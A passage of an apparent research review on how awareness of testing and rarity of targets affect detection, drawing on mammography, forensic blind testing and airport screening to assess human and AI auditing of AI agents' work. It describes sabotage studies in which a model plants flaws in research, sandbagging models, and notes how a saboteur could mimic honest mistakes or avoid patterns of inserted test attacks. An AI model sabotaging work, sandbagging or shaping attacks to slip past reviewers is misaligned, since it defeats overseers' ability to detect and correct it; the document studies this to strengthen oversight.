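In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) propose a simpler reason, which is that the radiologists in Gur's study had computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas, only in the clinic. An older study that also found better performance in the clinic had provided extra ultrasound and magnified images there. By contrast, Evans and colleagues used mammograms with computer markings in both of their settings.

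Soh and colleagues kept the available information as similar as they could between the clinic and the test. Ten expert readers reread 200 of their own past cases under test conditions. Overall accuracy scores tended to be higher than in the clinic, though the difference was significant for only a few readers. The detection rate also tended to be higher, but not significantly. The false-alarm rate barely changed, which is evidence against a simple shift in criterion.

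However, the choice of cases favoured the test. Half of the readers' sets contained ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed, and the other half contained fewer missed ones. This fixed the clinical detection rate in advance, at 50% or somewhat higher. Some of the misses were probably momentary lapses that the reader would not repeat, so detection would tend to improve on rereading even if the setting had no effect. Selection can also favour the clinic if researchers draw mostly on cancers that the clinic detected, because the clinical detection rate is then nearly perfect from the start.

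Inserting cases with known answers avoids both problems, because the researchers choose the cases before anyone in the study has read them. The Boston result therefore deserves more weight here than either rereading study, although it is based on 50 cancers at one hospital.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

Researchers have tried many ways of helping people find rare targets, and most have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the prevalence effect, and showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. In another experiment, filming the participants improved detection overall but left the prevalence effect as large as before. This suggests that being watched and expecting frequent targets can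 each raise detection independently. If so, an evaluator who announced a test but kept attacks rare would remove only part of the inflation in measured performance.

Another method did eliminate the effect. Participants picked the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether a target was present, and in pictures with a target they often picked it. The effect came back when other researchers also asked participants to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. People could often find the target and still say it wasn't one.

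Bursts of frequent targets have had more success. In an experiment Wolfe's team published in 2007, participants searched 1,000 luggage images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Between these images, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images with feedback, and half of the images in these blocks contained a target. As Chen and Howe describe it, participants then missed targets no more often at 2% prevalence than at 50%, but they also raised more false alarms. Later studies with newly trained baggage screeners and with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, found that bursts also made participants better at telling targets from non-targets. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts.

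Reward can also reduce the effect, as it did in a 2023 experiment by Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, cited by Caruso and colleagues. False feedback increased both detection and false alarms in a study described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017). The researchers told participants that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials where they had correctly answered "absent".

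Probe trials are test cases with known targets, scattered through the ordinary work, with feedback after each one. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. In the ordinary block, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In the other block, the researchers added 50 displays, either as one burst in which half had targets or as scattered probes that all had targets. Both additions raised detection on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to answer "absent", averaging about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8.

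In further experiments, students searched for either a T or an O, and probes helped only in proportion to how often they contained the matching letter. Eye tracking indicated that the probes drew attention towards shapes like those they contained, while students inspected about the same number of items. Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to a higher perceived prevalence and not to feedback alone. The 50 scattered probes also raised the actual share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%.

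Chen and Howe tested whether catch trials, which are added images that always contain a target, could replace double reading. Breast-screening services in Victoria, Australia, have two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settle disagreements. In the experiment, only one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add catch trials, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They told participants about the added images because a real clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

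With catch trials, participants searched for longer before answering "absent" (about 23 seconds compared with 14 in the first experiment). They found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and neither experiment showed a convincing gain in discriminability. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The comparison was with two readers rather than one, so the result doesn't show that catch trials are useless.

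How much a second searcher helps depends on whether both searchers miss the same targets. If each misses 30% of targets independently, both will miss only 9%. Wolfe's team found that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, but a later study did find a benefit from a second searcher. *Errors in visual search* offers the possible explanation that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but miss many of the faint ones consistently. A second searcher would then help most with clearly visible targets.

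Tests with frequent targets can still identify good searchers. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students with targets present in 50% of trials and in 10%, and scored them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. The average score fell from 56% to 40% when targets were rarer, but students' scores in the two conditions correlated at 0.67. A test that tells auditors an attack is present might therefore show which auditors are better, even if it overstates how many attacks they would catch.

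### From pictures to agent records

The radiologists in the Boston laboratory averaged less than two minutes per case and the students in Becker's experiment needed about three seconds, whereas Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors ninety minutes of active work. Some misses in fast, easy searches happen because people press "absent" out of habit, and these misses disappear when participants can correct their answers. An auditor who has to write down a probability after an hour of reading is unlikely to make that mistake. But stopping early could do more damage in a long record, because the auditor may leave whole files unopened.

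Auditors would also learn how rare targets are in a different way from participants in visual search experiments, who see hundreds of pictures in a session, often with feedback. At a prevalence of 1%, an auditor who spent ninety minutes on each record would encounter about one attack per 150 hours of work, and would rarely find out about a miss. The auditor's expectations would come mainly from instructions, colleagues and earlier experience with agents. This makes the auditor's criterion harder to predict from the search experiments, especially since deciding whether odd code is careless or malicious resembles sorting borderline cases. Without feedback, an auditor might gradually start to treat ordinary sloppiness as suspicious, which would raise false alarms and perhaps detection too.

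However, the radiologists in Boston had a d′ of 1.4 to 1.8, while the human auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues had a d′ of about 0.3. At 0.3, a rational auditor who expected sabotage in 1% of records and considered a miss no worse than a false alarm would flag almost nothing. Auditors in routine review could therefore see their detection rate fall proportionally more than the radiologists did, unless the auditors' employer made clear that a miss was far worse than a false alarm.

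Tumours and misplaced letters also don't adapt to the people looking for them, whereas a capable saboteur could make an attack resemble an honest mistake or put it where reviewers seldom look. Becker's results make this a particular concern for companies that hope to keep reviewers alert by adding synthetic attacks. If these mainly improve detection of similar attacks, an agent that learned what they usually look like could choose a different kind.

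## Blind tests in forensic laboratories and at airports

The Boston mammogram study could not separate the effect of knowing about a test from the effect of cancer being rare, because both changed when the radiologists moved from the clinic to the laboratory. Tests of forensic laboratories come closer to isolating the effect of awareness. Police usually send in a driver's blood because they suspect the driver was drunk, so the analyst has no reason to expect a negative result and the prevalence effect should matter little. Laboratories that test blood and urine have also taken declared and blind tests for decades, and in a few studies researchers sent them the same samples in both kinds of test.

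### Why forensic scientists distrust declared tests

Forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests to keep their accreditation. A supplier sends samples with known answers, and the analysts report what they find. Analysts are usually told that they are being tested. They would probably notice anyway, because the packaging, paperwork and case numbers differ from those of real evidence (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

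People tend to change their behaviour when they know someone is monitoring them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. In a laboratory the change can be deliberate. Peterson and Gaensslen (2001), in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, describe a 1988 survey of how medical laboratories handled test samples. Some analysed them several times, passed them to a designated analyst, tested them straight after calibrating the equipment, or waited until conditions were ideal. Another study found that doctors' office laboratories in one small area had colluded on the answers. American laboratories must now attest that they give test samples no special treatment. Britain's Forensic Science Regulator tells laboratories not to run checks on test samples that they would not run in casework, and suggests introducing the samples blind.

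Most of these practices raise test scores without the analyst concentrating harder. A manager who gives the test to the best analyst raises the score, and a company that chose its most careful engineers for a control evaluation would raise its score in the same way.

Declared samples also tend to be easier than real ones. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, note that in declared tests of firearms examiners, the accepted answer is typically that two items came from the same gun or from different guns. Real evidence includes bent bullets and fragments, for which the right answer may be that nobody can tell.

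Finally, a declared sample skips the usual steps of collection, storage and intake, so it can't reveal mistakes made there, while a blind sample that starts at the police property room can. Blind tests may therefore uncover more errors even if analysts treat both kinds of sample identically, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to analysts knowing they are being tested.

### How Houston makes a mock case

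The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory that works mainly for the city's police, began blind testing in September 2015. Its Quality Division runs the programme and reports to senior management, separately from the sections that analyse evidence.

Hundl and colleagues report that the division first studied what police normally send to each section. To make a test case, staff invent a suspect, choose a real street address and obtain a genuine case number from the police records system. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. For a drugs case, they often use drugs that the police were about to destroy, after a supervisor has analysed them. For a fingerprint case, they use the prints of staff volunteers, which the local database holds under false names.

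An employee takes the package to the police property room and gives it the same kind of barcode as real evidence. The request for analysis carries the name of a real police officer who has agreed to this. The Quality Division tells the officer about each case because an analyst may call with a question.

Case managers then collect the package along with real evidence and deliver it to the section. They keep investigators and analysts apart so that an analyst doesn't learn, for example, that the suspect has confessed. This separation also helps keep the tests blind, because analysts rarely speak to the officer who supposedly sent the evidence. For blood tests, the case managers know which kits are mock cases and put no more than one in each rack.

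Most sections assign the cases at random. After the analyst reports a result, the Quality Division compares it with the expected result and records who did the work and which instruments they used.

The analysts know the programme exists but not which cases belong to it. An analyst who suspects a mock case can report it and explain why. A correct guess earns a $10 coffee-shop gift card and a wrong one costs a dollar, so guessing pays off on average when the analyst is more than about 9% sure. By 2018, the division aimed to submit mock cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework, which meant 30 a month for seized drugs and one for firearms.

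### Few errors, and a generous definition of success

By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 cases and recognised 51 of them as tests.

| Section | Completed | Recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Firearms, second examinations | 40 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
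| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms, mock cases | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital forensics | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 | 0% |

In the 40 re-examinations, the examiners knew that they were checking a colleague's work but couldn't see the colleague's conclusion, so these were not blind tests in the sense used here. Excluding them, analysts recognised 5.9% of the cases as tests.

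Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the Quality Division's staff began writing with their other hand. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their readings were almost identical. Another analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody would normally hold one. A firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

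The blind tests found few errors. Hundl and colleagues classed all 901 results as satisfactory and traced the unexpected ones to mistakes in preparing the samples. In one case, the Quality Division had contaminated cocaine with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both.

However, a case could count as "satisfactory" even if the examiner didn't find the right answer. If an examiner searched the fingerprint database and the donor's record was not among the candidates, the case was still satisfactory, because the examiner could not have picked a record that the software hadn't offered. Even when the donor's prints were in the database, only 41.7% of searches in the blind programme put them on the candidate list. If an analyst developed no prints from an object, the case was satisfactory as long as the analyst had used the correct sequence of techniques.

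Two satisfactory cases also contained oversights that led the laboratory to change its procedures. In one, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone. In the other, a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint processing. They went ahead with the drug analysis, which made fingerprint processing impossible. A declared drug test probably would not have included the box.

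The blood-alcohol results are the most precise. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports on 317 blind cases between September 2015 and July 2018. Analysts found no alcohol in any of the 89 negative samples. The other 228 had target concentrations from 0.08 to 0.25 grams per 100 millilitres, and the average results were 0.4% to 6.3% below target, within the laboratory's measurement uncertainty of about 9%. The results did not differ significantly between the eight analysts or the three instruments. The samples with a target of 0.08, the legal limit for driving in Texas, all gave results between 0.073 and 0.078, so a result that was accurate by the laboratory's standard could still fall on the other side of a legal threshold.

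Firearms examination depends more on judgment. Neuman and colleagues analysed 51 mock cases, reported between December 2015 and June 2021, in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases under a microscope. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they often reached no conclusion.

| True answer | Comparisons | Correct conclusion | Inconclusive | Wrong conclusion |
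|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Different guns | 143 | 26% | 74% | 0% |

The laboratory doesn't count an inconclusive answer as an error, and for a badly damaged bullet it may be the only defensible answer. Neuman and colleagues also made many comparisons difficult on purpose, partly by using different guns of the same class, so the rates may not match those in casework. An examiner who demands very strong evidence for either conclusion will make few errors but will often answer "inconclusive". By the same standard, an auditor of AI work who wrote "inconclusive" on three-quarters of the sabotaged records and flagged the rest would make no errors, yet most of the sabotage would go through.

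### What a missing declared arm leaves open

Houston did not also give the same analysts the same samples in declared tests, so its results can't directly show how much awareness changes performance. But nearly all the work analysts did without knowing they were being tested was satisfactory by the laboratory's own standard, so a declared test of these samples could hardly have exaggerated performance by that standard.

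The limit is tighter when there are more cases. If the cases were independent, no failures in 901 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. For the 51 firearms cases, the figure is about 6%. The limit also applies only to outright errors. The Houston data can't rule out that firearms examiners who knew about a test would have spent longer at the microscope and given fewer inconclusive answers.

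The programme may also have changed how analysts work. Hundl and colleagues report that the gift cards made analysts unusually alert to possible tests, so the results could overstate how well analysts perform in a laboratory without such a programme.

Most importantly, knowing that a sample was a test could hardly affect the blood results. An instrument measures the alcohol, and an analyst who follows the procedure will get nearly the same number whether or not the sample is real. By contrast, the auditors in the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues had to decide which files to open, how long to keep looking and whether an odd choice was deliberate.

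### The same samples, declared and blind

Older studies of urine testing compared how laboratories performed on declared and disguised samples, and some of the differences were very large. Peterson and Gaensslen trace the first comparison to LaMotte and colleagues, who ran trials in 1973 and 1975. LaMotte's team gave laboratories a set of declared samples and, at the same time, an identical set that hospital administrators or doctors submitted as ordinary patient samples. In every comparison with data for both sets, the laboratories detected a greater share of the drugs in the declared samples.

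Hundl and colleagues report that false positives were also more frequent in the blind samples. A stricter criterion alone would have reduced false positives, so the gap probably arose partly because the laboratories did the routine work less carefully.

Hansen, Caudill and Boone published the best-known comparison in 1985. From 1973 to 1981, they sent each of 13 laboratories 100 blind urine samples a year. They compared the results with those of declared tests that the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had run from 1979 to 1981. The laboratories gave fewer correct answers on the blind samples and missed more drugs. Their blind results did not improve significantly over the years, although testing methods had advanced.

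Mason's 1981 review covered the CDC's blind urine tests from 1973 to 1980. According to Peterson and Gaensslen's summary, laboratories gave correct answers for 36% to 60% of the blind samples, compared with 100% in declared tests by post and during site visits. Mason also looked at two laboratories that took part in two blind studies in 1980. They averaged 64% and 41% incorrect answers, and nearly all the errors were missed drugs.

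The CDC found a smaller but still serious gap when it looked beyond drugs of abuse. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) compared postal tests, site visits and blind samples in several areas, including blood lead and medicine monitoring. Blind scores were 27 percentage points below the laboratories' cumulative averages on the postal tests, and every laboratory's blind performance was unacceptable. The studies by Hansen, Mason and Boone cover overlapping years and draw on the same agency's programme, so they should not count as three independent confirmations.

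The blind and declared conditions differed in more than awareness. When a doctor asks for a drug screen without naming a particular test, the laboratory may choose a cheaper and less sensitive one. Hansen and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason for the missed drugs. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) suggested the same in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, after sending declared and blind samples to 50 commercial laboratories, with drugs at concentrations typical of casual use. A laboratory that chooses a cheap method for a vague request may be doing what its customer pays for. The blind result would still describe what patients get, but some of the shortfall would come from the request rather than the analyst's attention.

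Another weakness of Hansen's comparison is that its declared results covered only the last three years, while its blind results covered nine. LaMotte's study gives better evidence that the same laboratories performed differently on blind and declared tests, because identical sets were sent at the same time.

Declared results from that period also overstated the industry's performance because they left out many laboratories. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported accuracy of 90% to 95% on declared drug tests in two national programmes, but only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled.

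### Smaller gaps from the late 1980s

The American Association of Clinical Chemistry tested urine laboratories with declared samples in 1987. Critics objected to the lack of blind samples, so the association repeated the study with them in 1989. Other researchers made similar comparisons for HIV tests. Peterson and Gaensslen give these results:

| Comparison | Declared | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| CDC urine tests, 1973–1980 | 100% correct | 36% to 60% correct |
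| Clinical chemists' urine tests, 1987 and 1989 | 99.2% correct | 97% correct |
| US Army HIV tests, 1988 | 100% correct | 99.6% correct |
| Split HIV specimens, 1996 | 11 errors in 6,967 | 16 errors in 6,967 |

In the clinical chemists' studies, the false-negative rate rose from 0.8% with declared samples to 2.4% with blind ones. Misses about tripled, though detection fell by only 1.6 percentage points. How much such a gap matters depends on the damage each miss does.

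The 1996 study had the strongest design because it held the specimen and the laboratory constant. Schalla and colleagues divided each specimen and sent one part to a laboratory blind, as an ordinary patient sample, and another to the same laboratory as a declared test. Fourteen errors occurred only in the blind part, nine only in the declared part and two in both. Chance could easily produce a split of 14 to 9, so the study gives no good evidence that laboratories performed differently when they knew they were being tested, and any difference must have been tiny.

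Results for blood-lead tests were more mixed. In a study of 22 laboratories, six scored above 80% on declared samples but below 80% on blind ones, and for two of the six the gap exceeded 35 percentage points. Chance could put a laboratory near the pass mark on either side of it, but it is a less convincing explanation for a gap that large. In *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) judged most of the differences between declared samples and routine specimens clinically insignificant, but still thought occasional blind tests might discourage laboratories from taking special care with declared samples. An average can therefore hide a few laboratories whose declared results are badly misleading.

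Peterson and Gaensslen attribute the smaller gaps in later studies mainly to better technology and higher standards, and note that some studies were too small to detect a difference. The newer tests were also so accurate that extra care could improve the results very little. A laboratory that gets 99.6% of blind samples right can gain at most 0.4 percentage points from knowing it is being tested.

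Review of AI agents' work probably has more in common with the drug tests of the 1970s than with modern HIV testing. The auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues flagged only 55% of the sabotaged work even though they knew about the test, so their performance could fall a long way without that knowledge. They also chose how thoroughly to look, and a reviewer can save effort just as a laboratory can pick a cheaper method. The laboratory studies don't show how large the fall would be, but they make it unsafe to assume that it would be as small as in modern HIV testing.

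### The 46% claim

Both Houston papers state that blind testing can reduce error rates by as much as 46%. The figure comes from an economics experiment that involved no forensic laboratories, reported in Cowan and Koppl's *An experimental study of blind proficiency tests in forensic science* (2011).

In the experiment, a sender, who represented a forensic laboratory, reported information to a receiver, who represented a judge or jury. Cowan and Koppl gave senders a financial incentive to report inaccurately, to imitate a laboratory's bias towards one answer. They then added random audits with a penalty, as a substitute for blind tests. The senders' error rate fell by up to 46%, depending on the strength of the bias, and the receivers' by up to 26%.

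The incentives explain much of this. In one condition, an inaccurate report earned the sender 25 cents more than an accurate one if nobody checked it, but $5.25 less if there was an audit. With a 10% chance of an audit, the average effect of misreporting was

0.9 × $0.25 − 0.1 × $5.25 = −$0.30

A sender who wanted to make money should therefore have reported accurately. In another condition, senders still gained 15 cents on average by misreporting. Cowan and Koppl found that audits reduced errors only when the penalty was large relative to the payoff.

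The 46% reduction was measured in a game that only modeled forensic work. It is a relative reduction, so an error rate of 10% would fall to 5.4%. The CDC studies compared scores on declared and blind samples, whereas Cowan and Koppl measured whether the threat of an unannounced check made people more honest.

The experiment is still relevant to a company that plans to announce a programme of blind insertion, which might improve routine review if reviewers faced consequences for misses. But the senders in the experiment knew the right answer and were tempted to misreport it, while a reviewer who overlooks sabotage usually doesn't know it is there. A penalty can encourage that reviewer to search harder, but the reviewer could still miss a well-hidden attack.

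### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

Airports have had the worst results in unannounced tests. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests (96%). In 2017, it reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round. The department keeps the full results classified, so the public figures come from unnamed officials.

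These results are good evidence that determined people could get forbidden items through the checkpoints as they operated at the time, but they can't show how much better the screeners would have done if they had known about the tests. Screeners who knew might have caught 10% of the same items or 90%, and the covert results are consistent with both. Knowing would have raised the detection rate by about 6 percentage points in the first case and about 86 in the second.

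In Houston, blind results were nearly perfect, so awareness could hardly have improved them. A very poor blind result like this one leaves much more room for improvement, but it doesn't show how much awareness would help.

Several other causes could produce a high failure rate. The testers may know the system's weaknesses better than most attackers and choose items that exploit them. An item may also pass because a scanner can't detect it or the official procedure doesn't require a search, and in either case even an alert screener would miss it. Real weapons and bombs are also rare among passengers' belongings, so even screeners who knew the government was running tests that month might expect to find nothing in any particular bag.

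Screening bags by X-ray is hard even without an adversary. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) that objects in an X-ray image overlap and look partly transparent, and that the colours show only a rough category of material. Explosives usually appear orange, but so do foods and fabrics. Screeners often take only about six seconds per image while passengers queue. They can miss a weapon because they never look at it, or because they look at it and fail to recognise it. Telling screeners about a test might make them search longer, which would help them find weapons they would otherwise never look at, but it would help less if they can't recognise the weapon.

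The published failure rates also come without a false-alarm rate. Even if screeners caught far more items during an announced test, nobody could tell whether they had looked more carefully or just sent more bags for a hand search.

### Fictitious threats in real bags

Airports also run blind tests during ordinary work. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to clear the bag, the software reveals the fictitious threat and records whether the screener caught it. Screeners know the system is running but not which bag will contain the next image.

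This lets an employer measure each screener's detection rate under real working conditions, including fatigue and long queues. It also allows many more tests than undercover teams could run. But, like the probe trials in Becker's experiments, the added threats make targets more common and come with immediate feedback, which could counteract the prevalence effect. The recorded rate therefore applies to screening with the software on, and screeners might do worse without it.

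The choice of pictures also affects screeners' scores. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which practice made people much better at identifying targets, but part of the improvement applied only to the images they had practised on. If the software draws on a small library, experienced screeners may learn its pictures, and their scores will then overstate how well they would recognise an unfamiliar weapon.

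False alarms are harder to measure. Screeners may reject a bag because they see something forbidden or because its contents overlap too much for them to be sure it is safe. In the second case, a hand search that finds nothing doesn't mean the screener made a mistake. The same ambiguity arises when reviewers of agents' code send back a harmless change because they can't follow it.

Projected threats test only whether the screener reads the image correctly, since there is no object in the bag for a colleague to find. A covert test with a real object also tests the scanner, the hand search and the communication between staff. A screener could therefore catch most projected threats at a checkpoint that fails most covert tests. The difference between the two detection rates would not measure the effect of awareness, because neither test tells the screener in advance which bag to suspect.

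## Experiments with people auditing AI work

An auditor of an AI agent's work usually has no list of specific problems to look for, and must judge from code, results and logs whether anything is wrong. Several experiments have measured how well people do this, mostly with auditors who knew there might be a problem.

### When half the records contain sabotage

The study by Shenoy and colleagues has the most detailed results. Its 25 auditors knew to expect sabotage in half the records, but in 104 audits of 90 minutes each, they could barely tell sabotaged research from honest research. Their median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. Their AUROC was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.77), which is not significantly better than guessing. The average squared error of their estimates was 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.250 they would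 have scored by answering 50% every time.

Auditors also had to say what the saboteur had done. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, they wrote five guesses, each with a proposed fix. The saboteur had planted 33 flaws, and the researchers called 17 of them major. A flaw was major if a project's main conclusion depended on it. Counting each flaw once for every auditor who could have found it gives 155 cases. Auditors fully identified the flaw in 17% of these cases, partly identified it in 9% and missed it in the rest. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not identified by anyone, even partly.

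Auditors' suspicions often did not match the flaws they found. They found no major flaw in 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged work, yet flagged 30 of the 55 at the 50% threshold. In at least seven audits, then, the auditor correctly flagged the work without finding a major flaw. One auditor correctly identified the sabotage but still rated the research as probably honest.

Nine AI models audited the same 22 records. The table compares the human auditors with three of the strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

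| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27% |

The weaker models scored near or below the human auditors. The stronger ones did well even though, unlike the people, they couldn't run experiments, read another model's audit or learn the answer after each case. But two of them were newer than any model the people could use. With only ten projects, the confidence interval for each difference between these models and the human auditors includes zero.

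The researchers had also developed the AI auditors' instructions using the first four projects, which could have inflated the AI auditors' scores. But the gap widened when those projects were left out, with Fable 5.1's AUROC rising to 0.79 and the human auditors' falling to 0.51. The AI auditors' general instructions also gave the 50% base rate, so the AI auditors had the same warning as the human auditors.

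### How the stated 50% shaped the results

The human auditors flagged 47 of their 104 records (45%), close to the share their instructions had told them to expect. Because they could hardly tell sabotaged records from honest ones, their detection rate had to be close to the share of all records they flagged. Flagging records by coin toss would have caught half of the sabotage on average. The measured detection rate of 55% therefore depends mostly on how many records the auditors were willing to flag, which the instructions may have influenced.

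A company with limited staff might need its auditors to flag only 1% of honest records. Under the model of two equal bell curves, auditors with the same AUROC would then catch about 2% of sabotaged records, and an AI auditor with Fable 5.1's AUROC would catch about 7%.

Shenoy and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the auditors' behaviour fixed when they calculated a precision of 1.6% for a prevalence of 1%. In 10,000 records, the measured rates would give about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones.

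The researchers caution that a different prior could change the auditors' behaviour, and the effect could be large. Auditors who expected one record in a hundred to be sabotaged would probably not keep flagging a third of the honest ones. If they made a full Bayesian adjustment, only records whose probability of sabotage they would have rated above 99% in the original test would still pass the 50% threshold. Only two audits of sabotaged records reached 90%, and no audit of an honest record did, so the detection rate would fall from 55% to at most 4%.

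Precision could be higher or lower than 1.6%. If auditors raised no false alarms, every flag would be real. But zero false alarms in 49 honest audits is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%, in which case fewer than 1% of flags would be real. People usually adjust less than the theory requires, so the detection rate would probably be between 4% and 55%, which is too wide a range to be much use to a company.

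If the AUROC is really 0.59, a blind test could lower it by at most 0.09 unless auditors became worse than chance. The 17% identification rate could fall further, because auditors had to make five guesses even if they thought the research was honest, and graders credited a correct guess however little confidence the auditor had in it. The median confidence was 30% for correct guesses and 20% for the others, so a research team would have struggled to know which fix to apply. A reviewer doing ordinary work might never write down a guess held with so little confidence.

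### Programmers reviewing an agent's code

In another experiment, reviewers learned partway through that work that looked fine might not be. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an obvious error that made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch.

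According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality, and passing them did not guarantee correct code. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report telling participants about the planted defects. Participants worked through two rounds, each with one task of each kind, and saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). After failing a task they had felt confident about, one participant reported thinking that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checking more thoroughly from then on.

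In the second round, participants' knowledge was closer to that of people in a declared test, while the share of defective tasks stayed the same. A defect counted only if they fixed it, so they couldn't improve their scores just by becoming more suspicious. Few other experiments on AI work come this close to separating the effect of forewarning from that of prevalence.

Practice could also explain the improvement. By the second round, participants had used the interface for three full tasks and seen what sort of requirements to expect. The share of silent-defect tasks in which they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one barely changed, from about 92% in the first round to 91% in the second, but the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants targeted their checks better and interpreted them better. Either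 practice or forewarning could have that effect, and no group went through the second round without feedback.

The sabotage study provides weak evidence that forewarning mattered. Its auditors also learned the right answer after each case, but they knew from the start that half the records contained sabotage. Feedback could therefore give them practice without making them much more aware of the danger, and their results did not improve with the number of audits they had completed. Their cases were much harder, though, and many auditors completed only a few, so practice might still help on shorter tasks.

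The choice of defect affected the results more than the round did. Participants resolved 1 of 12 silent defects in the hardest task and 9 of 12 in the easiest. The improvement between rounds was still statistically significant after Dissanayake and colleagues accounted for these differences, but either round's average would have been very different with other defects. Detection rates in control evaluations likewise depend on which attacks the red team chooses.

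A visible failure may also have made participants more alert for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If alertness fades that fast, a reviewer who sees long runs of good work would rarely be as alert as one in a test with frequent attacks.

But the 9% comes from only six participants and is suspiciously low. Participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects they met before the visible failure in the same round. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the six should have returned to about that rate. The intervening success might have reassured them. They might also have been unlucky, since one success in eleven is compatible with a true rate of up to about 41%. The difference remained significant after adjustment for task difficulty, although only two tasks appeared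 in both groups. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Four of every six tasks contained a defect, so the agent was wrong far more often than a useful coding agent would be. This should have made participants more watchful than in their normal work, so even the first-round figure is a doubtful guide to routine review. However, one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. The study also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, such as how often participants "fixed" code that was already correct.

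Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, so their own impressions would not have revealed the problem.

A smaller study, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), points in the same direction. In its 14 coding sessions with AI assistants, only two participants caught security problems that nobody had mentioned to them. One noticed a missing access check immediately, and the other asked the assistant whether there were further concerns. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

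### Games in which auditors investigate whole models

Other experiments have asked auditors to judge a model instead of one piece of its work. Three of the four teams in Anthropic's hidden-objective game succeeded, but they had no harmless models to judge. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game included harmless models to test for false accusations, and the results were much worse.

Two of the five models in that game were sandbagging. In the first phase, the blue team accused all three harmless models and recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one harmless model, but lowered its estimate of the probability that the other sandbagger was sandbagging to 49%. It therefore still judged only two of the five models correctly.

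The scoring rules probably encouraged some of the accusations, since a sandbagger counted as caught only if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates to improve its chances of winning. An auditor in routine work has no such incentive, and might be reluctant to accuse a model because an accusation could delay a release.

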